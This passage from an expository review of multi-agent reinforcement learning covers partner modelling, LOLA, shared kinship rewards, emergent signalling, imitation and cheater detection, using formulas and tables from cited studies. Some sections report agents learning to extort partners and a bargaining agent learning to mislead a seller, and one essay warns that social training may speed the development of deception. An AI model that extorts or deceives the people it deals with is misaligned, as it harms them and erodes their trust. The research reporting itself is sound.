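In another version, the network also predicted where the agents would report objects to be. This required training data on the agents' reported beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale in that form. They also left open how to use such a network in an agent that has to act, so the experiment does not show that predicting false beliefs would earn an agent more food.

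### Influence as a reward

Models of others can also supply signal by changing what the agent is rewarded for. Jaques and colleagues gave agents extra reward for affecting what others do. An agent's total reward is αe + βc, where *e* is the ordinary reward from the game, *c* is its influence, and α and β set how much each counts. The influence of agent *k* is

c = Σⱼ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)]

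The sum runs over the other agents *j*. The first distribution describes what agent *j* does in situation *s* given what *k* actually did. The second averages what *j* would have done over all the actions *k* might have taken. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second.

Suppose agent *k* is equally likely to step left or right. If it steps left, its partner goes left with probability 0.9, and if it steps right, with probability 0.1. On average the partner goes left with probability 0.5. For stepping left, agent *k* earns

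0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

By symmetry, agent *k* earns the same reward for stepping right. If the partner went left with probability 0.9 whatever agent *k* did, the influence would be zero. The agent gets this reward at every step where its choice affects the partner's action probabilities, even when no apple is in sight.

In the first experiments, the program calculated influence directly from the other agents' networks. In one game of Cleanup, an agent with the influence reward learned to stand still unless it was heading for an apple. A neighbour could therefore infer from its movement that an apple was nearby, even if the neighbour could not see it. In Harvest, agents without the influence reward hardly learned.

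Jaques and colleagues then gave each agent its own model of the others, trained on the prediction task described above. Each agent estimated its influence by using this model to predict what the others would have done if it had acted differently. These agents collected more apples as a group than agents that had the prediction task but no influence reward. They also beat the best earlier results in both games, which came from agents that could see one another's rewards.

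Rewarding influence does not guarantee cooperation, however, because an agent can also change its neighbour's path by standing in the way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may depend on the game and on how the designer balances the two rewards. The extra signal also comes from the designers' decision to reward influence rather than from the food supply.

### Partners that learn

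All these methods treat the other agent as something to be predicted. But the other agent is also learning, and what it learns depends partly on how the agent treats it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, uses this dependence. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from a naive learner, which changes its weights θ₁ in whatever direction raises its own expected reward V₁, as though its partner's weights θ₂ were fixed. LOLA adds a second term:

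change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to the agent's weights and its partner's weights, respectively. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain if its partner's policy changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Suppose agent 2 helps agent 1 with probability *q*, and agent 1, if helped, helps in return with probability ρ. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, so V₁ = q(3 − ρ) and V₂ = q(3ρ − 1). Let *q* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

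V₁ falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in ρ, so a naive agent 1 learns to return fewer favours. Agent 2 gains nothing by helping while ρ is below one third, so it learns to stop helping, and cooperation collapses. With LOLA, agent 1 also takes into account that more help from agent 2 would be worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 to it, and that each unit increase in ρ raises agent 2's incentive to help by 3. If η is 0.1, the extra term contributes 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84. This outweighs the loss of 0.5, so agent 1 learns to return more favours while still pursuing its own reward.

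Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of agents in two games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. The other was matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is random play. In some runs the agents had exact gradients, and in others they estimated the gradients from play.

| Pair of agents | Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | Average reward per round | Equilibrium play in matching pennies |
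|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In a more complex game, a red agent and a blue agent each earned a point for taking any coin, but if one took a coin of the other's colour, the other lost 2 points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents with access to their partner's weights took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

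LOLA is also inconsistent because each agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA agents therefore behave "arrogantly", trying to shape a partner's learning without accounting for the partner's attempts to shape theirs. They can also move away from stable policies that neither agent has a reason to leave.

### Learning about a partner during the game

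More recent methods let agents discover how their partners learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), a naive agent sees only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games, so it can observe how its partner changes between them, and it learns from the reward it collects over the whole series.

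Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners by behaving so that the partner did best by cooperating, while they took a larger share of the reward. When two agents that had learned to extort met, each pushed the other into cooperating. Agents trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware partners cooperated reliably with other learning-aware agents. But a group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, because none of them could watch a partner learn in the usual way.

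This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead, but try to extort each other and both do badly when they look many steps ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment in a two-player version of Cleanup, where an agent can temporarily freeze its rival. Learning-aware agents froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods. They left most of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods, because less fighting and a cleaner river meant more apples.

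Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents do not need separate groups of naive and learning-aware partners. Their agents used sequence models, networks that base each action on everything that has happened so far in the game. These networks can adapt during a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of the games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen habits, and was not told which kind it was facing.

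Against random opponents, the agents had to work out during a game who they were playing and how best to respond. Weis and colleagues froze an agent at this stage and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two extorting agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation. Agents trained against the full mixture of opponents learned to cooperate without these separate stages.

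Removing either ingredient led to mutual defection. Agents defected if they trained only with another learning agent, or if they were told at the start of each game whom they faced. An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to infer anything from the opponent's moves, so in this setting the opponent has less opportunity to influence it during the game, and the pressure that produced cooperation disappears.

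This is some of the clearest evidence that training against varied opponents can teach an agent to adapt to others without further weight updates. However, it comes from a game with only two actions. The designers also generated the opponents at random, so it doesn't show whether a population of foragers would supply enough variety by itself.

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent with a built-in ability to estimate what kind of agent its partner is. It cooperates with partners it judges to be like itself, and this led to cooperation in evolutionary simulations.

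### How deep to reason about others

While an agent predicts its rival's behaviour, the rival may be predicting the agent's. Researchers use orders of theory of mind to describe how many levels of this mutual prediction an agent considers. A zero-order agent predicts its rival's behaviour from past behaviour alone. A first-order agent assumes its rival is a zero-order agent, a second-order agent assumes its rival is a first-order agent, and so on.

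In rock-paper-scissors, reasoning more deeply about a rival does not always help. Suppose both players chose rock in the last round. A zero-order player expects rock again and plays paper. A first-order player expects paper and plays scissors, a second-order player expects scissors and plays rock, and a third-order player expects rock and plays paper. The third-order player beats the second-order player but loses to the first-order one. A player wins by reasoning exactly one step deeper than the rival, so finding out how deeply the rival reasons matters more than reasoning as deeply as possible.

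Experiments in economics, psychology and linguistics suggest that people reason only a few steps deep about one another. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked whether this limit might be evolutionarily optimal rather than a shortcoming. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, studied the question with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing sum or leave it for the other. A first player who reasons perfectly backwards from the end of the game claims at once, when the sum is smallest. In their simulations, strategies with limited reasoning evolved and flourished, provided that individuals sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

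Simulated bargaining suggests another reason to limit modelling to a low order. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a first-order buyer learns to mislead a seller about what it wants. A second-order seller responds by distrusting almost everything and pricing cautiously. A third-order buyer then has little to gain and acts much like a first-order one. Meanwhile, the computation grows exponentially with the order. An agent of order *k* that considers *M* possible types of opponent has to solve about Mᵏ planning problems, so five types require about 5 at the first order, 25 at the second and 125 at the third.

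The same thing happened with LOLA. Foerster and colleagues built a version that assumes its partner uses LOLA rather than naive learning. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 per round, whereas a second ordinary LOLA agent would have earned −1.04. These results come from small games, but they suggest that agents competing to out-think each other may stop learning to reason more deeply after two or three steps. An arms race could still continue in other ways, for instance through strategies that rivals have not seen.

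### Shifting targets, familiar partners and simple cues

A model of another agent goes out of date when that agent learns. Suppose an agent has watched its rival for 1,000 games, but the rival changed its strategy 100 games ago. 90% of the agent's data then describes a strategy the rival has dropped. Using only the last 100 games would avoid this, but would make random errors in the agent's estimates about three times as large. Foerster and colleagues fitted their models to recent behaviour. Papoudakis and colleagues left partners that learn at the same time to future work, and Mon-Williams and colleagues also kept their partners' policies fixed. Much of the evidence that modelling works therefore comes from experiments with partners that are easier to model than the ones in premise 3, which never stop learning.

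Models can also overfit to familiar agents. A ToMnet trained on agents with very regular habits predicted the same regularity in new agents, so its predictions were worse when they were less regular. Training on a mixture of regular and erratic agents largely solved this, because the network learned to distinguish the two kinds from a few moves. But a population that trains together for a long time may become more alike, as the programs in Core War seemed to, and its members would then get little training signal for modelling unfamiliar agents.

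An agent can predict well what others will do without modelling their minds. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describe a replication of ToMnet that accurately predicted agents' paths in a false-belief test. About 10% of its training data were false-belief scenarios, and the paper attributes the model's success mainly to patterns in that data, not to any representation of what the agents believed.

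This objection is weaker against the original ToMnet, which gave similar results even when its training data contained no swaps. But it could still have relied on a simple rule that agents respond to what is near them and ignore what is far away. In an open grid, this rule gives nearly the same predictions as a model of what each agent has seen. An experimenter could tell the two apart by placing a wall that blocks the agent's view of a nearby swap.

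## How agents come to cooperate, signal and copy one another

An agent that can predict its partner has no particular reason to help it, and may use the prediction to reach scarce fruit first. Designers can give it a reason by rewarding each agent partly for what the others earn. Sharing information may then benefit the agent that shares it. A beginner can also avoid a lot of trial and error by watching an agent that already knows what to do.

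### Relatives that share rewards

A gene that makes an animal give food away should disappear, unless the food tends to reach others with the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when such a gene spreads. If *c* is the cost to the giver, *b* the benefit to the receiver, and *r* their relatedness (roughly, the chance that they share the gene), the gene spreads when

rb > c

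Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so a sibling's gain of 3 counts as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is worth giving up 1 for. Cousins have a relatedness of 0.125, so the same gain to a cousin counts as only 0.125 × 3, or about 0.4, which is not worth the sacrifice.

In reinforcement learning, a designer can write relatedness directly into the reward. Agent *i* then receives

Σⱼ kᵢⱼeⱼ

where *eⱼ* is what agent *j* earns by itself and *kᵢⱼ* is the kinship between the two, with an agent's kinship to itself set at 1. At a kinship of 0 an agent cares nothing for the other's earnings, and at 1 it values them as much as its own.

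Kinship can change what kind of game the agents are playing. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma under this rule, using the earlier payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

| Kinship | Reward if the other cooperates | Reward if the other defects | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Always defect |
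| 0.5 | Cooperate 4.5, defect 5 | Cooperate 2.5, defect 1.5 | Do the opposite of the other |
| 0.75 | Cooperate 5.25, defect 5 | Cooperate 3.75, defect 1.75 | Always cooperate |

Strangers and close relatives can play this game without predicting what the other will do. An agent's best action depends on the other's action, as premise 2 requires, only when their kinship is between 1/4 and 2/3. This is a reason to include distant relatives in a population, though the range depends on the payoffs and some games have no such range.

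It vanishes in the game that *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) used to test this kind of reward. Each agent had a string of made-up genes, and the kinship of two agents was the fraction of genes they shared. Cooperating cost an agent *c* and gave its opponent *b*, whatever the opponent did. In one experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, all played one another. An agent could tell its opponents apart but could not see their genes or remember what they had done, so it had to learn how to treat each of them from reward alone.

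The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose kinship exceeded *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If the benefit is three times the cost, for example, an agent should help any opponent that shares at least three of its six genes. Without the shared reward, all the agents defected. The match with Hamilton's rule is to be expected, because cooperating changes an agent's total reward by exactly *kb* − *c*, so any agent that learns to maximise this reward will follow the rule.

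In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. There were eight groups of eight agents, and each group had its own genes. Agents cooperated more when most of their connections were within their own group, since helping everyone then mainly helped relatives.

Agents can also evolve to help relatives without any such reward. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that ate plants, reproduced and died on a grid. Each newborn inherited its parent's network with small random changes, and the network then stayed fixed for life. An agent could give an adjacent agent a plant's worth of energy, which did not help the giver survive. Agents could see which neighbours were infants and which were their own offspring.

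The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. The more feeding lengthened infants' lives, the more often agents fed others and the more they favoured their own offspring. The relationship was loose, with the benefit accounting for about a quarter of the variation in feeding (on a logarithmic scale). It weakened when agents could no longer recognise their offspring, and weakened more when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Staying close to relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, and it requires much less brainpower.

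*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces genetic relatedness with the importance of another robot's task relative to the robot's own. In the paper's simulation, two robots that have to swap places would normally block each other. Under the rule, they go around each other, and the one with the less important task backs up and takes the longer detour. The robots calculate when to give way, so they do not have to learn it.

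Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved. Suppose ten agents' earnings are independent and have the same variance. If an agent has a kinship of 0.5 with each of the other nine, its reward has 1 + 9 × 0.5² = 3.25 times the variance of a selfish agent's reward. It would therefore need about 3.25 times as many games to measure equally well how a change in its policy affects its own earnings.

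### The Metta game

Bloomin and Softmax's project builds degrees of kinship into a world of limited resources. In Metta AI's grid world, agents see only a few squares around them. They harvest diamonds, convert them into energy at chargers, and use the energy at a "heart altar", which gives them reward. Every action uses energy, so an agent that wanders or fights has less left for the altar. According to the documentation for MettaGrid, the software that runs the game, the resource generators refill over time, and altars and chargers need time to recover between uses.

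An agent can attack another to freeze it for a while and steal its resources. The target can defend itself with a shield, which drains energy for as long as it is on and drains more with each attack it absorbs. An agent that knew when an attack was coming could save energy by turning its shield on only then. Agents can also give one another resources and leave markers as signals.

The designers can assign each pair of agents a random kinship score, divide the agents into teams, or arrange them in larger families and clans. Metta AI expects agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. It argues that purely competitive games often reach an equilibrium that agents struggle to improve on. Cooperation adds possible behaviours and is supposed to "smooth" the space between them, so that agents can keep improving in small steps. Bloomin likewise presents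 the full range between cooperation and competition as a way to avoid stagnant, overly adversarial behaviour.

There is little published evidence for this claim. The project's documentation describes the game and the hypothesis but reports no results. Softmax's *Essays and research*, a list of the laboratory's writing up to October 2026, contains essays and mission statements, and no title refers to an experiment on kinship. A direct test would be to train separate populations of mixed kinship, only strangers and only close relatives, then compare how long each kept learning new skills.

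Softmax has since used a simpler form of shared reward. In Cogs vs Clips, a game described in Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, agents gather resources and defend their colony for a single team score. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random, so designers can identify agents whose teams do better than expected. This measures how good a teammate an agent is, but doesn't test whether mixing kin with strangers keeps agents learning. Softmax later retired CoGames, the software package for the game, in favour of its current platform.

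Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, gives Softmax's more recent argument for social training. Language models learned some programming by reading code, but became much more reliable once developers trained them on problems where a program could check the answer. Agarwal expects the same of social reasoning, and proposes training models in environments where bargaining, reputation and repairing trust have real consequences. He also warns that these environments might speed up the development of deception. The comparison with programming is weak in one respect, because a test can establish whether code works, but the value of a social strategy depends on who else is in the population.

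### Random kinship in practice

The closest published test of Metta's idea is *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), which predates the project. Baker began each training game by splitting the agents into random groups. Within each group, he drew random weights for how much each agent valued its own earnings and those of the others. Agents saw only noisy versions of these weights, and some had better information than others. Baker expected an agent unsure whether another was a friend to learn to judge it by its behavior.

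Because the weights were an input to the network, Baker could later set all sharing to zero and test how the agents behaved when each cared only about its own reward. In one test, five agents played a game in which they repeatedly chose a partner or sat out. Two agents that chose each other earned 2 each. An agent whose choice was not returned lost 2, while the agent it had chosen gained 1. Agents trained only on their own reward formed no pairs and earned nothing, while those trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted most of the game.

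In Oasis, a game set in a simulated physical world, three agents had enough food for only two. They received a reward of 1 for each step they survived and a large penalty for dying, and they could attack one another. Dead agents came back at the edge of the area after 100 steps. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among agents trained with random and uncertain sharing, up to 90% of the deaths in a game fell on one agent, because the other two teamed up to keep it from the food. Agents trained this way also died less often and earned more on average than the selfish ones.

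This supports part of Metta's claim, since a mixture of relationships got agents out of an equilibrium where selfish learners got stuck. Uncertainty seems to have mattered too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained in teams with equally shared rewards, knowing exactly who was on which team, never learned to return cooperation and punish defection. But Baker did not test whether the agents kept learning for longer or became better at unrelated tasks. Progress was also slow, as 1,000 rounds of training in Oasis took about 3.8 million games. Agents trained in fixed teams of two against one still did better.

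Shared reward makes new behaviour worth learning, such as choosing an ally and staying with it, though it doesn't teach these skills directly. How much agents learn depends on the mix of close relatives and other agents around them, because an agent surrounded by reliable close relatives has little reason to watch them.

### How a sound acquires a meaning

Philosophers and game theorists study the origin of meaning with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Suppose one agent, the sender, can see which of two bushes has fruit. It makes one of two sounds, "ba" or "di". A second agent, the receiver, hears the sound but can't see the fruit. It then picks a bush, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the bush with fruit.

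At first the sounds mean nothing. But suppose that, by chance, the sender says "ba" 60% of the time when the fruit is on the left and 40% of the time when it is on the right, and says "di" otherwise. If the fruit is equally likely to be in either place, a receiver that goes left on "ba" and right on "di" will find it 60% of the time, so the receiver learns to do so. The sender can then get more reward by always saying "ba" when the fruit is on the left and "di" when it is on the right. This code develops from a chance difference in how the sender used the sounds, and the opposite code would have worked just as well.

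The process can also fail to start. The receiver gains nothing by listening if the sender's sounds are unrelated to the fruit, and the sender gains nothing by using sounds consistently if the receiver ignores them. This is also an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by changing alone.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) showed how serious this difficulty becomes in larger games. One game was based on a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light, which the prisoner can switch on or off. The light is the prisoners' only way to pass on information. A prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there, and the group wins 1 if this is true and loses 1 if it is false. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, each agent has 4^88,572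 possible policies.

The researchers compared two ways of learning to signal. In the first, agents learned which messages to send by trial and error, as with any other action. In the second, messages during training were continuous numbers, so the program could calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error and use the result to correct the sender's network. After training, the program reduced each message to on or off.

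With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy within 5,000 games. After the second day, the prisoners used the light to show whether one or two of them had visited the room. With four prisoners, trial-and-error learners with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. Agents did best when they all used copies of the same network and corrections were passed back to the sender.

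In a harder task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's digit from four on-or-off messages. Agents that received corrections invented a binary code for the digits, while the trial-and-error learners failed. Foerster and colleagues use a simpler example, where the right action depends on what both agents see, to explain why trial and error can get stuck. Until the receiver understands the messages, each one leads to success and failure equally often, so the average reward gives the sender no reason to prefer any message. Corrections from the receiver do not cancel out in this way, because they depend on what the receiver saw and did.

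This feedback requires a training program with access to both agents' networks, so foragers that learn separately would not receive it. These agents also shared their rewards completely, which such foragers would rarely do.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) reported that agents working towards goals in a simulated world learned to combine abstract symbols into messages with a vocabulary and a simple syntax. A compositional language needs fewer words than a list with a separate signal for each message. For example, 3 words for actions, 5 for places and 4 for agents make 12 words, which can express 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 instructions. When the agents in the study could not send symbols, they communicated by pointing and by guiding one another.

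### Signals that nobody uses

Messages can look meaningful even when they have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or intends to do, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver believes or does. For example, an agent that hums whenever it turns left shows positive signalling even if no other agent is present.

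Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games with an added message channel, and found a case in which the messages predicted the senders' actions but had no effect on the receivers. This can happen because a sender's network computes both its action and its message from the same internal features, so the two become related by accident. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out that even positive listening, in which messages affect the receiver's behaviour, is a weak requirement. A receiver meets Lowe and colleagues' definition if it reacts to a single message in a single situation.

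A researcher can test whether an agent is listening to a message by changing the message and seeing whether the agent acts differently. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a measure of this causal influence as the only measure that establishes listening.

Codes that work may still be unlike human language. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a sender and a receiver on 1,000 inputs, some much more common than others. People tend to use short words for common things, but these agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages. Long messages were not penalised and were easier for the receiver to tell apart. Penalising the sender for length made the code more efficient. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that an agent may also use a word in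 one sense when it sends and another when it receives, in which case the agents have several separate codes and no common language.

### Silence between competitors

All the successful codes above emerged between agents that wanted the same outcome. Suppose instead that an agent finds a bush with 6 fruits and can eat at most 4 before the rest spoil. It eats 4 if it keeps quiet, but if it calls another agent over, they eat 3 each. Calling loses the caller 1 fruit and gains the other agent 3, so by Hamilton's rule the caller should do it only if their kinship is above one third. Strangers should keep quiet, or send each other to an empty bush. Once receivers learn to ignore misleading calls, callers gain nothing by making them.

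In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had agents bargain over a set of items and let them exchange symbols with no fixed meaning. Self-interested agents failed to use the symbols effectively, while agents that shared their rewards learned to communicate with them. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues showed that partly competing agents can also learn to communicate, as long as both benefit, and that they communicate more when their interests overlap more.

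Scarcity makes information about food more valuable, but it also gives agents more reason to hide that information. Signalling remains fragile in recent work, as it was among the machine-code programs in *Tapes Together Strong*.

Many recent experiments avoid the problem by starting with agents that already have some means of communicating. In Softmax's Cogs vs Clips, agents can communicate only through movement and a fixed set of emotes, such as a heart, and have to work out what their teammates mean by them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The whole group settled on one name, although each model had information only about its own past encounters. But these models had already learned language from human text, and their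 weights stayed fixed. The result shows how a group can form a convention, but it is little evidence about whether a need to communicate would have made the models more capable.

When two agents develop a new code, they gain a new ability, because neither could do the task before. But the code usually remains tied to the game and partners that produced it, and it carries only information that some agent already had.

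### Learning from experts

An agent can learn from a skilled neighbour that isn't trying to teach it. If an expert always walks to a bush that has food, a beginner that follows it will find the food without searching. Reinforcement learners learn to follow experts less readily than one might expect, because an agent is rewarded for following only if it happens to follow an expert all the way to the food, and it may never try.

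Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents had to visit several goals on a grid in a hidden order, and lost points for visiting them in the wrong order. An agent exploring alone can easily learn to avoid the goals. Experts that knew the order moved around the same grid, but ordinary reinforcement learners usually did not learn from them.

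The researchers then trained the agents to also predict what they would see next. Experts were part of the view, so the network had to represent how they moved in order to predict well. The agents could already see the experts, but they needed this additional learning signal to use what they saw. With it, they learned to take cues from the experts and acquired skills that agents trained alone did not. They could also follow new experts in new surroundings, where agents trained to imitate experts directly did badly.

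An agent that relies on an expert may be helpless without one. Ndousse and colleagues therefore had agents play some of their training games alone. Agents trained this way kept the skills they had learned socially and did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

DeepMind tested a more demanding form of copying in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). Agents in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed from game to game. With five spheres, there are 24 possible orders for going round them. The agent had to learn the route by following an expert that knew the order, then continue after the expert left partway through the game.

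To measure copying, the researchers compared the agent's score in three conditions: with the expert present throughout, with the expert present for the first half, and alone. If *E* is the expert's score, the measure is

½ × (score with expert throughout − score alone) / E + ½ × (score with expert for half − score alone) / E

The measure distinguishes agents that remember the route from agents that only follow the expert. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0. An agent that scores nothing alone but follows perfectly gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75 if it forgets the route as soon as the expert leaves, and 1 if it remembers the route.

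DeepMind's agents learned to do both in worlds they had not seen. They could also copy a human player, although they had trained without recorded human data. The training combined a memory, experts that came and went, a task of predicting where other agents were, and worlds that the program varied to keep them suitably difficult. The agent had a reason to use its memory because following alone stopped earning rewards whenever the expert left.

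These agents adapted to a new demonstration within a single game, without any change to their weights. This makes copying a fairly general ability, although both experiments tested it only on finding a route. However, the agents copied experts that already knew the route.

Agents that copy more reliably accumulate more skills from the same rate of invention, but copying cannot replace invention. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the previous generation's skills and invents *n* new ones. The number of skills then settles at n / (1 − f). With one invention per generation, agents that copy 90% of skills end up with 10, and agents that copy 99% end up with 100. With no inventions, the number falls to zero unless copying is perfect.

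In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) found such an accumulation in trained agents. Each generation could learn from the one before but also had to learn independently. With the right balance, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Copying helped build new ability because each generation could start exploring from what the last one had learned.

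## Why detecting betrayal is demanding

Kinship gives agents a reason to help relatives but not strangers. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers showed that natural selection can also favour helping strangers, as long as they return the help later. This arrangement lasts only if helpers can recognise cheats, which accept help without returning it, and stop helping them. Otherwise cheats do better than helpers and spread through the population.

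Trivers applied his model to animals that clean other species, to birds' warning calls and to people. He suggested that gratitude, trust, suspicion, guilt and some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy evolved to regulate exchanges of help. If so, dealing with strangers favours agents that are good at both cheating and catching cheats, and when one agent gets better at either, others could have something new to learn.

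### How good a detector has to be

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1). After each round, the game continues with probability *w*. The partner cooperates until it catches the agent cheating, and then defects for good. Each time the agent cheats, the partner catches it with probability *q*.

Cheating once gains the agent T − R, which is 2. If the partner notices, the agent gets P instead of R in every later round, and so loses R − P, which is also 2, each time. There are w/(1 − w) later rounds on average, so the agent does at least as well by cooperating if

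q × (R − P) × w/(1 − w) ≥ T − R

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − w)(T − R) / (w(R − P))

The same condition applies to an agent that plans to cheat in every round.

| Chance that the game continues (*w*) | Average number of later rounds | Detection rate needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If the game is more likely to end than to continue, cooperation is not worthwhile for an agent even when its partner catches every attempt to cheat. In a long relationship, a partner that catches one attempt in nine already makes cooperation the better choice, so catching more brings no further benefit. Skill at detection matters most between these extremes, when agents meet often enough to punish one another but not so often that a crude detector is enough.

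### What detection takes

An agent has to tell its partners apart and remember how each has behaved, or a cheat can exploit it again. Animals with small brains can do this. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could attack an owl near a pair that had helped them or near a pair that had not. Thirty went to the pair that had helped them, and the other two stayed at their own nest.

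Some cheats are also easy to spot. Vampire bats share blood, and they seem to recognise a cheat when a bat with a swollen stomach refuses to share. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, point out that people cannot rely on such a cue. Human agreements vary endlessly, so people have to understand an agreement to know whether somebody has broken it. A simulated world where agents can trade only one kind of fruit is closer to the bats' situation.

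Agents also need to distinguish cheating from bad luck, since a partner that brings no fruit may not have found any. Suppose the partner wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability *f* in each round. The detection rate needed then becomes

q ≥ f + (1 − w + wf)(T − R) / (w(R − P))

When *w* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, this is 0.31 instead of 0.11. Honesty protects the agent less, and the agent has less future cooperation to lose. An honest agent's expected total falls from 30 to about 20.5.

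An agent that did not see what happened may have to rely on what others tell it. Suppose 10% of agents are cheats, and a witness accuses 80% of cheats but also 20% of honest agents. After one accusation, the chance that the accused is a cheat is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A second accusation raises it to 64% if the witnesses are independent, but leaves it at 31% if the second witness is only repeating the first. The agent therefore has to work out where each witness got its information and what that witness might gain by lying.

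A simple strategy can do well without meeting most of these demands. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As he recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, the first was won by the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat also won the second, which had 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists. Axelrod and William Hamilton then argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can start in an asocial world, thrive among many other strategies and resist invasion once established.

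A tit-for-tat player needs to remember only its opponent's last move, but it relies on knowing for certain what that move was. The tournaments in effect set *q* to 1. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they go on taking turns to defect. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. More memory could help, because a player that remembers a long record of cooperation has reason to overlook one defection.

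### Networks that evolved to deal with cheats

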